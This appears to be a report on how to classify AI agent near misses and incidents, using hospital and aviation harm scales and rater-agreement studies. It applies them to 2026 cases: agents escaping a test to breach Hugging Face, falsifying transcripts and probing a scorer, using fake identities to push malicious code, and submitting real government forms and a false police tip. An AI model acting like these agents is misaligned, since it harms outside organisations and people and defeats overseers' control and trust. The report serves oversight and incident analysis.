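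Hospitals have the same problem. Runciman and colleagues define a no-harm incident as one with no "discernable" harm, but whether harm is discernable depends on how carefully someone looks. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a pair of experts reviewed the same patients' records twice, a year apart. They found 34 cases of harm from drugs in the first review, then missed two of those and found two others in the second. A label should therefore be dated, and the company should be willing to change it.

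Other harm is reversed, as with the restored table. Runciman and colleagues distinguish a mitigating factor, which stops or limits an incident's progress towards harming the patient, from an ameliorating action, which makes up for harm afterwards. Setting a bone broken in a fall is an ameliorating action, because the patient has already been harmed. Likewise, restoring the table did not turn the deletion into a near miss, because work had already been interrupted. If the delete command had only moved the table to a recycle bin and the staff's searches had kept working, the bin would have been a mitigating factor and nobody would have lost any time.

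The most widely used scale for medication errors, the NCC MERP index, follows the same logic. *NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity* lists categories from A, for circumstances that could cause an error, to I, for an error that contributed to a death. Category E includes temporary harm that needs treatment. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents*, a study of ambulance care for children, matches the index to the WHO terms, with A and B as near misses, C and D as no-harm incidents, and E onwards as harmful incidents.

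It is less clear whether the extra care and resources that an event requires count as harm. The NCC MERP index puts an error that leads only to extra monitoring in category D, which means no harm. The ICD-11 guide, by contrast, advises coders to record harm if the patient needed treatment or stayed longer because of the event, or if someone consulted a specialist. Runciman and colleagues classify the use of extra resources separately, as an outcome for the organisation.

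If every cost of responding counted as harm, investigating a near miss would turn it into an incident. Two engineers might spend two days checking the logs after the blocked deletion, and their wages would count as harm. The company that investigated most carefully would then have the worst record. A reasonable compromise is to count the cost of repairing damage, such as the engineer's time spent on the backup, and to record investigation costs separately. But if an agent breaks into another company's systems, that company has to pay for an investigation it never asked for and can fairly call the expense a harm.

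The classification of unauthorised access with no known misuse also depends on the reference outcome. The access is already an incident if that outcome is a breach of confidentiality, but at most a near miss if it is fraud with the stolen data. Calling it a near miss also requires good evidence. Complete logs might show that the intruder never opened the files, but if logs are missing, nobody may know whether the data was misused. A category like the Airprox Board's D would be useful, because it lets an assessor record that the risk could not be determined instead of guessing that there was none.

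Distress is difficult for the opposite reason, because it is easy to find. Runciman and colleagues count suffering as harm and define suffering as "the experience of anything subjectively unpleasant", including fear and grief. Taken literally, this definition means a patient who is frightened by seeing the wrong blood on the drip stand has suffered harm, even if a nurse removes the blood in time. The event is then both a near miss, because the patient avoided a bad transfusion, and a minor incident, because the patient was distressed. Delay can also count as harm. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found 247 cases of avoidable harm, 91 of which involved delays in assessment or in getting appropriate care.

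Many tiny harms can add up to a large one even if no single event looks serious. If 10,000 companies used the same agent and each had one €50 outage a month, like the one with the restored table, each company would see only twelve trivial incidents a year, but together they would lose €6 million. That is more than the €5 million that the invented company would lose with its customer database.

A severity scale can allow for this if it covers everyone affected by a common cause. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) classify scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and define severity by how many people an event affects and how badly. Their mildest class, "deviation", is for events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. One restored table would fit this class, but the same fault in 10,000 companies might be much harder to contain.

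### Do trained raters agree?

Even with a clear scale, two people may read the same case and choose different categories. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

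In the prison study, McFadzean and colleagues report 92.9% agreement on whether there was avoidable harm in 3,447 cases that two general practitioners (GPs) had reviewed. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12. Nearly all the records contained no harm, so two reviewers who marked harm at random, but equally rarely, would have agreed about 92% of the time.

Raters agree more about medication errors when they work from short written scenarios. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of an American error-reporting system sorted 27 scenarios with the NCC MERP index. Kappa was 0.61, and it rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six. Giving the raters a paper or computer algorithm made no difference.

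Doctors in a later study agreed much less when they used the same index. In *Development and interrater agreement of a novel classification*, two senior doctors and two doctors near the end of their training rated 174 cases in 2022. Kappa was 0.33 for the NCC MERP index and 0.47 for the Clavien-Dindo scale, which surgeons use for complications. The raters and cases differed from those in the 2007 study, so the index alone can't explain the drop.

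Rewording a harm scale may only move the disagreement to different categories. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes a survey sent to 921 hospital safety managers in 2011 and another, with a revised scale, sent to 13,280 in 2012. Kappa was 0.51 for the old version and 0.47 for the new one. With either version, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score in three of the nine scenarios. Respondents using the old scale had trouble telling an injury "limited to additional treatment" from temporary harm, which again raises the question of whether the response to an event counts as harm. Those using the new scale confused moderate harm with the levels on either side. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) also found relatively poor agreement among nurses who used AHRQ's definitions.

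Some raters may confuse what happened with what could have happened. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 110 nurses rated a mislabelled specimen as moderate harm and 103 rated it as a sentinel event, the hospital term for the gravest cases. A wrong label may cause no harm, or it may lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong person. Nurses who had the second outcome in mind would naturally choose the higher rating.

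Raters also disagree about whether any harm occurred. In the study of older patients, kappa for whether a drug had caused harm was 0.24 between different reviewers, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was 0.74 when the same reviewers repeated their own work, so each team was fairly consistent but applied its own standard. McFadzean and colleagues compared the GPs' judgements with the study team's in 335 cases and found 69.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.37. The GPs often saw harm where the team saw poor care without harm.

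In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine clinicians rated 400 cases and agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm, which is what separates a minor incident from a near miss. A count of deaths is therefore much more reliable than a count of minor incidents, and a small change in the number of minor incidents may come from a change of raters.

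However, raters can agree well. In *Critical review development and testing of a taxonomy*, which covers both adverse events and near misses, four raters with minimal training sorted 59 emergency-department scenarios. All four chose the same main category for 46 scenarios, and at least three did so for 55.

There is less evidence about ratings of AI incidents. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind it, which uses the language model Claude Sonnet to process the reports in the AI Incident Database. The model summarises each incident and lists the harms, then scores their severity in a separate request that contains only that list. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications.

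His spot checks suggest that the model's severity score differs from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. On a five-point scale, two points can separate a minor harm from a severe one. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantified ones, so harm to democratic norms is presumably harder to score than financial loss. The scores differed much more for a few incidents, in some cases because the reports were thin or inconsistent.

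These figures can't be compared directly with the hospital results. Mylius gives neither a kappa nor the number of incidents he checked, and he compares the model with a human evaluator rather than human evaluators with each other. Trained clinicians often disagree too, so some of the 20% may reflect cases with no clear answer. He advises treating trends in the data as illustrative until further validation. A practical advantage of a language model is that it can rate the whole collection again whenever the scale changes.

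### Recording the parts separately

Much of the trouble comes from asking one label or score to do several jobs. A company can instead record the realised severity, the potential severity and the remaining barriers in separate fields, along with the reference outcome. For permanent data loss, the two invented events would look like this:

| Field | Blocked deletion | Restored table |
| --- | --- | --- |
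| Realised severity | None | None so far; the ten-minute outage counts under interrupted work |
| Potential severity | Loss of every customer record | Loss of the saved searches |
| Barrier that held | Permission setting | Backup |
| Barriers behind it | Confirmation step and off-site backup, or none | None |

Anyone can then work out the label they need. A regulator that counts only actual harm would look at the realised severity, and an engineer looking for weak defences would start with the barriers. The two can use the same records even if they disagree about what "near miss" means.

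Other fields already do some of this. The UK Airprox Board's *Contributory factors and risk ratings* lists the causes of each event under nine barriers against mid-air collisions. The Board also grades the barriers' effectiveness separately from the risk category. Stix and colleagues rate severity separately from persistence, which is how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun. Runciman and colleagues thought it desirable in principle to record the nature, severity and duration of harm separately. They also warned that the three overlap and that earlier scales had tended to merge them.

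The main weakness of separate records is that potential severity is a judgement. An assessor has to imagine a different course of events, and the answer depends on how much they change. If the permission setting had been missing but the off-site backup had worked, the company might have lost a day's work to the blocked deletion. If the backup had failed as well, the deletion would have cost €5 million. An STPA analyst assumes the worst-case conditions when identifying hazards, which favours the higher figure. The Airprox Board forbids its members to speculate about what might have happened if something else had also gone wrong.

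The Board's rule makes ratings more consistent, but applying it still takes some imagination. A member who puts an event in category B because emergency action "averted a likely collision" has to judge what would have happened without that action. The rule also doesn't distinguish a near-collision of gliders from one of airliners, and ratings for an agent that can reach both trivial and vital data need to reflect that kind of difference.

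A company can instead limit how far assessors may depart from the facts. In the study of intravenous feeding, the experts assumed that the error had reached the child and took everything else from the record. Under an equivalent rule for agents, assessors would assume that the barrier that stopped the event had failed and leave the others as they were. The rating would then depend on whether the backup would have worked, which an engineer can test.

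Using several judges also helps. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* averaged the scores that a doctor, a nurse and two pharmacists gave to 67 errors. An average below 3 counted as minor, 3 to 7 as moderate and above 7 as severe. But an average can hide disagreement. If two judges gave an error 1 and the other two gave it 9, it would average 5 and count as moderate, although no judge rated it moderate. The feeding study used a majority vote instead and left errors without a majority out of the main analysis. This represents disagreement more accurately, but it removes the most disputed cases from the statistics.

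Training can bring judges' ratings much closer together. The pharmacists in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* rated the same records, discussed their differences, and reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on potential severity before they began collecting data. A year later they agreed perfectly. This doesn't show that their ratings were accurate, because the researchers used the most experienced pharmacist as the standard, and the others could have learned that person's mistakes. Pharmacists also know a great deal about what an overdose does, while nobody has comparable experience with the effects of most things an agent could do.

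For agents, it would be safer to record potential severity as a range and state the assumption behind each end. The entry for the blocked deletion would range from a day's lost work, if the off-site backup works, to a €5 million loss, if it doesn't.

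## How should the agent incidents of 2026 be classified?

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an incident under almost every definition in use, yet it fell below California's reporting threshold. In British government tests the same month, agents targeted real people and organisations but did no known harm, partly because one person refused to accept malicious code. The visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent to a live American government site could have done little damage, but they may get the same label as the breach under the American guidance of October. Most disagreements over how to classify these cases come from the choice of reference outcome, while others come from facts that took weeks or months to emerge.

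### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Agents running on an unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

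METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the attack mainly served to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, took login credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected, but it had to rebuild a research cluster that the agents had also taken over.

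The breach also included near misses of worse outcomes. The agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but it never reached a released product. Inside OpenAI, they planted tampered software where other systems could have loaded it, but the company found no evidence that any did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the whole episode a "warning shot", which treats a real incident as a near miss of something larger.

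Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and according to the blogger Dubach it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside its own network. Its staff linked this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

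OpenAI could have found out earlier that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. On 8 May, an agent tried to get internet access and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the agents' unapproved activity, but the on-call responders saw no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents used an internal server so heavily that it went down, and investigators discovered the next day that someone or something had gained administrator control of it.

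Under the October guidance, which judges events by whether agents breached their limits, the failed attempt on 8 May would be a control near miss. The successful attempts that followed would be control incidents, although they hurt nobody outside the company. The responders in July instead treated the problem as a compromised server. They took it offline, removed the exposed credentials and told the supplier about the flaw. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The responders had repaired one flaw, but the agents were still looking for others when cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

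METR could check only part of this story. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. The May events and the later attack on OpenAI's own network were outside its remit, so the evidence for them is mainly OpenAI's account.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge in July, running it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents did not have to escape containment.

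In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful. One member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment.

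AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

The malicious code was a near miss because one maintainer rejected it. The permission setting that blocked the deletion would reject the same command every time until an administrator changed it. A maintainer who is tired, new or busy might let malicious code through, and this agent had considered returning under a new identity. One refusal doesn't show whether maintainers would reject such code 99% of the time or only half the time.

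If the maintainer had let the code through, the next defence would have been only the caution of the project's users. AISI's alert stopped the agents, but it could not have recalled code that someone had already installed.

A defender of open-source software could reply that review by a maintainer is an official safeguard, and that it worked. AISI credits standard good practice and human judgement, but concludes that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. This judgement would be easier to test if the project's rules were known. When one reviewer refuses a change, a project that also requires a second reviewer and an automatic scan has more margin left than a project that relies on that reviewer alone.

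According to AISI, the 19 actions were not separate incidents, and most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they should not count as 19 near misses. An analyst could record one event, 10 affected runs or 19 actions, but has to state which unit was used.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed its more serious cases first. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were attacking targets that the tests presented as simulated, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew this until late July.

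These cases are hard to classify under a definition based on an operator's limits. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but its instructions did not restrict where it could look for the answer. An assessor could argue that the models did roughly what the test asked and that the people who set it up made the error. Even then, the affected organisations would still have suffered an intrusion.

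A later assessment by Anthropic weakened that argument for one case. Mythos 5 had gone to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation, but the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model still took offensive actions. The event therefore looks more like a control incident than it did in July, although the damage has not changed.

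On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases that it judged had "minimal real-world impact". Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that they included running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on access to public data.

The best-known case is the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the US State Department's public website. A spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* that the department did not process them because all were incomplete. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, attributes the submissions to a practice form that failed to load, after which the model found the real form and submitted it. This link is likely but not confirmed,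 because Anthropic did not name the agency in its example of the practice form, as PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out.

In another test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted an invented tip about someone near the scene who matched a description. A spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

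The two form cases involve similar behaviour but differ in how much harm they could have caused. A routine check will keep rejecting an incomplete visa application, and the worst likely result is some wasted staff time. If the filter had missed the false tip, detectives might have followed it or suspected an innocent person. The visa applications are therefore a poor guide to how harmful the next unwanted form could be.

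### Government websites in Australia and the United States

TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* mentions that OpenAI's models had earlier broken into government websites in Australia and the United States. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes the American events more mildly, as unforeseen interactions with the websites of agencies including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Neither article explains what the agents accessed, what stopped them, who noticed or how long it took to notice.

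The classification depends on whether the event was a break-in or an unforeseen interaction. An agent that broke into a portal holding citizens' records would have breached confidentiality even if it copied nothing, whereas one that sent odd queries to a page of public statistics might only have added to the traffic. Based on these two accounts alone, the Australian case belongs in the UK Airprox Board's category D, which is for events with too little information to judge.

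The Insider also reports that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website. The attack is a near miss under the outcome test, but the attackers were only presumed to be OpenAI's agents. If nobody can confirm whose agents they were, no developer will add the event to its count.

### How the labels compare

In the table below, only the SB 53 entry for Hugging Face is an official decision. The other entries come from applying each definition to the published facts, and an assessor could reasonably dispute several of these classifications.

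| Test or definition | Hugging Face breach | British tests | Visa applications | Australian websites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Incident | Near miss | Near miss at most | Unknown |
| Reach | Harmful incident | Near miss for the project; no-harm incident for people who received messages | No-harm incident | Unknown |
| Lost margin | None left for the private data | Very little: one person's refusal | Ample: routine checks | Category D |
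| Potential severity | High: tampering with code that others rely on | High: malicious code in public software | Low: wasted staff time | Unknown |
| OECD | Incident | Hazard | Hazard, if harm was plausible at all | Unknown |
| SB 53 | Below the threshold | Probably below the threshold | Below the threshold | Unknown |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Control incident | Probably a control incident | Control incident, if "significant" | Control incident, if the agents exceeded their limits uninstructed |

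The classification of the Hugging Face breach depends on how much harm a definition requires. Any harm to property is enough under the OECD's definition, so the theft of private data and the cost of repairs easily qualify. GovAI reports that California officials put the breach below the mandatory threshold, which is unsurprising, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

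The law's deception clause, which does not require harm, is the only one open to much argument. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. ExploitGym measures hacking rather than deception, so the exemption for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply. But the deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk. A few false entries aimed at a test scorer probably don't meet that condition, although an official who gave more weight to what the agents were learning to do might disagree.

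OpenAI notified the EU authorities, whose rules for general-purpose models cover serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured. But GovAI points out that these rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn. METR's investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI set its scope.

The outcome test and the American guidance use different reference outcomes. In the British tests, the agent failed to get malicious code into the project, so the incident was a near miss for harm. But the agent had already gone beyond its task by inventing people to deceive the maintainer, so a loss of control did occur. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, also treats the case as an example of the new category.

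That label is open to objection because AISI had allowed internet access and had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack). If a control incident requires a breach of a stated limit, it is unclear which limit the agents breached. The stronger reading is that the task itself set a limit, because the agents had a simulated network to attack and AISI classed the 19 actions as outside the scope of the test. Companies could label incidents more clearly if they wrote such limits down.

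The reach test gives a mixed result because the malicious code never entered the project but some messages did arrive. The OECD label is also uncertain. The maintainer lost time, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help remove what the agent left behind, so an assessor who counts that work as financial harm could call the event an incident. SB 53's deception clause fits poorly because the agent mainly deceived outsiders rather than its developer.

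**The visa applications** are a near miss at most under the outcome test, because incomplete forms could hardly have caused harm, but a no-harm incident under the reach test, because they reached a live government system. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident. That is reasonable if "significant" covers crossing from a practice site to a real one, but less so if it refers to consequences.

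The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, described the October cases as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. This description concerns the conduct, so it is largely compatible with Anthropic's phrase about minimal impact, which concerns the consequences. "Fraudulent" is harder to defend if it implies intent to deceive, because Anthropic concluded that the model that wrote the police tip appeared to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

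The American guidance could therefore give the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach the same label, so a minister would also need the severity ratings to decide which case to investigate.

### A hazard that several cases share

Several of these events began when an agent could not finish its task in the intended way. OpenAI reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. In Anthropic's case, the practice form did not load.

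Gomez and colleagues propose assessing events with a common root cause together. A regulator that did this might put the visa applications and the breach in one group. The shared hazard would be an agent that persists with a blocked task while it has a route to the internet. Because the group would include both trivial and serious outcomes, the mildness of the visa case would be less reassuring.

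The shared cause explains only some of the incidents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 agent incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found that six involved tasks that agents could not complete within their limits. AISI also saw agents go out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Fixing every impossible task would probably prevent some incidents, but not all.

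### Why "no harm found" is provisional

The cases took very different amounts of time to come to light.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 2 days at most for the victim, 9 for OpenAI |
| British tests | From 25 July 2026 | AISI, 28 July | 3 days |
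| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September | 72 days |
| One visa application | May 2026 | Anthropic, late September | 4 to 5 months |
| Nineteen visa applications | August of 2025 or 2026 | Anthropic, late September 2026 | About 1 to 2 months, or more than a year |

The uncertainty in the last row comes from conflicting press reports. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, cites a State Department official for the 19 applications and dates them to August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026, after the single application in May. The year determines whether Anthropic's checks missed the forms for a few weeks or for more than a year, though the damage is the same either way.

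AISI and Hugging Face found their cases quickly because the agents' activity looked like an attack. Anthropic found the false police tip only when it reviewed old transcripts, since a single web form submission looks like ordinary traffic. It began that review in July with cybersecurity tests, looking first for events as serious as those it had already reported, and later widened the search to milder cases. A list of Anthropic's July incidents drawn up at the end of that month would therefore have left out the police tip. Anyone comparing July with a later month would need to check that Anthropic had searched both equally hard.

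Late discovery also affects findings about harm. AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and human experts, so its finding of no harm has real support. But agents had sent harmful files to people outside the institute, and a transcript of an agent's actions can't show everything a recipient later did with a file. An entry of "no harm found" should therefore state how and when investigators searched. AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could add older events to the record.

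Missing or altered records weaken such findings further. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the misconfigured tests before 23 July and whether anyone had collected network logs. The office complained that an earlier reply had not addressed the question about unusual activity. If nobody collected the logs, investigators would have to rely much more on the agents' transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, METR showed that agents could falsify parts of their transcripts. The falsification it found was minor, but it is a reason to check a finding of no harm against records that the agents could not reach.

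Some published descriptions of the incidents have already changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search raised Anthropic's count of unauthorised access cases from three to four, all from tests built by the same partner. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists changes to what OpenAI has said publicly. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and clarified that the AISI case was separate. A database that merged the AISI and Hugging Face cases in July or August would have had to split them later.

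The public record is also missing most of the events that a near-miss system would collect. In 20 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the environment let the agent's unauthorised action take effect. His criteria also allowed for blocked attempts, so there are probably few of them because organisations rarely publish them, rather than because barriers rarely work. OpenAI's agent failed to reach the internet on 8 May, but the public learned of it only because later attempts succeeded and the company had to explain them. An analyst who treated the published cases as a fair sample would conclude that barriers against agents almost always fail.

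## Why is it harder to assign a probability to harm that has not happened?

Analysts normally estimate how likely a harm is by counting past cases and dividing by exposure. If the harm has never happened, there are no cases to count, so they have to model what would have happened if events had gone differently. For the blocked deletion, the model has to cover whether the confirmation step would have caught the command, whether the backup would have worked, and how soon anyone would have noticed. An engineer can test the backup, but nobody can observe what a distracted administrator would have clicked.

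### Errors in counting real harm

Rates of realised harm are often wrong too, because people do not report every harm and they disagree about who or what caused it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 AI privacy and ethics incidents, found insufficient reporting by both developers and users.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how many known incidents reach investors. They matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission over the following 12 months. Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in a recognisable form. For 3 more, the company reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the company discussed the same kind of technology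 or harm only in general terms, and for the other 22 they found nothing related.

The companies did not necessarily break any rule, since they only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. The few incidents they disclosed mostly had legal consequences or a large effect on the accounts, such as the roughly $478 million reported for General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. An analyst who counted AI harms from these filings would find some of the expensive ones and miss nearly everything else. The list of 307 incidents is also incomplete, because the database relies on media coverage and so misses failures that companies dealt with quietly.

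A single correction factor would not fix such a count, because companies disclose some types of risk far more often than others. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with company filings and checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk at all. Companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

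It can also be unclear which company an incident belongs to. Chincholikar and Chawla had a second reader independently match 80 incidents to companies, and that reader disagreed with the original match in 14. All 14 were among the 27 incidents that involved more than one listed company.

But an analyst can measure these errors and partly correct them. If an audit shows that the sales staff report only half of the tables they lose, the company can double its estimate of the loss rate, but no audit can find the customer databases that would have disappeared if a permission setting had been different.

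### Two questions about one event

After a near miss, people tend to confuse how likely the event was to end in harm with how likely harm is in future use. The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose the company learns that the permission setting was a leftover that an administrator could have removed any day, and concludes that the blocked deletion had a 1 in 4 chance of destroying the database. The administrator then makes the setting permanent and adds a second backup. The chance of a similar loss next year might now be 1 in 100,000, but the estimate for the past event should still be 1 in 4.

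Conversely, the total harm can be large even when each near miss is mild. Suppose each unwanted command has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the barriers. If 10,000 companies use the agent and each sees ten such commands a year, about 100 of the 100,000 commands will cause losses. Each of the others will be blocked and count as a mild near miss.

How likely a past event was to cause harm depends on the state of the barriers at the time. A forecast of harm also requires the rate of such events, the amount of future use, and some assumption about what will change.

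### The reference-class problem

Even a past attempt has no single probability of success, because the probability depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. In the British tests, a maintainer refused malicious code. If we hold everything fixed, including the person, the day and the suspicious messages, the probability that the attempt would succeed is close to zero, because the same maintainer would presumably refuse again. If we let the day vary, we have to allow for days when the maintainer is tired or busy. If we let the person vary, the probability depends on how often maintainers in general accept such code. It could be higher still if the agent can choose its target, since it might look for a neglected project with a careless reviewer.

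Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A single event belongs to many classes of similar events, and its probability depends on which class we use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates a metaphysical version of the problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the event's probability really is. Hájek thinks this problem disappears once we recognise that every probability is conditional on something. On his view, the attempt had one probability of success given this maintainer and another given a randomly chosen maintainer, but no unconditional "real" probability. The epistemological problem remains, because someone who has to act must still decide which of these probabilities to use.

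*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the reference class problem remains even if we treat a probability as a personal degree of belief, or credence, because we still have to decide which objective facts should constrain the belief. Someone who gives the malicious code a 10% chance needs a reason for that figure, and the reason will refer either to this maintainer or to some wider class of maintainers.

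The right reference class often depends on the purpose of the estimate. If the project's maintainers are deciding whether to add a second reviewer, they are the relevant class. A government that wants to know whether agents will get malicious code into public software should consider every project the agents can reach. The narrower class matches the event more closely but provides much less data, in this case one refusal.

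The choice can change the answer a great deal. Bouke compares the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks, which made up 93% of those that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board, with the other 700:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. An average over all 898 tasks would describe neither group well. The ratio measures discussion on an unauthorised channel, so unsolved tasks were not necessarily 47 times as likely to lead to a break-in.

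### How a harmless outcome affects judgement

When assessors estimate the danger of a near miss, they already know that it ended well. Experiments suggest that this knowledge is hard to set aside.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor performed a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew this figure, so they could learn nothing more from the result about the odds the doctor had faced. They still gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions with good outcomes 0.70 points higher. The same students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look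 smaller.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with a much larger sample of 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found the same result. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when a doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

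Baron and Hershey reported that the students they asked thought outcomes should not count. In the replication, only 44 people took that view, and most thought that outcomes should count. For the majority, the result may therefore reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good rather than a bias. But the 44 also gave higher ratings after a success, 1.71 against 0.96, so they did not follow their own standard. Neither experiment included a group that was not told the outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from leniency after a success, which is the part that matters for near misses.

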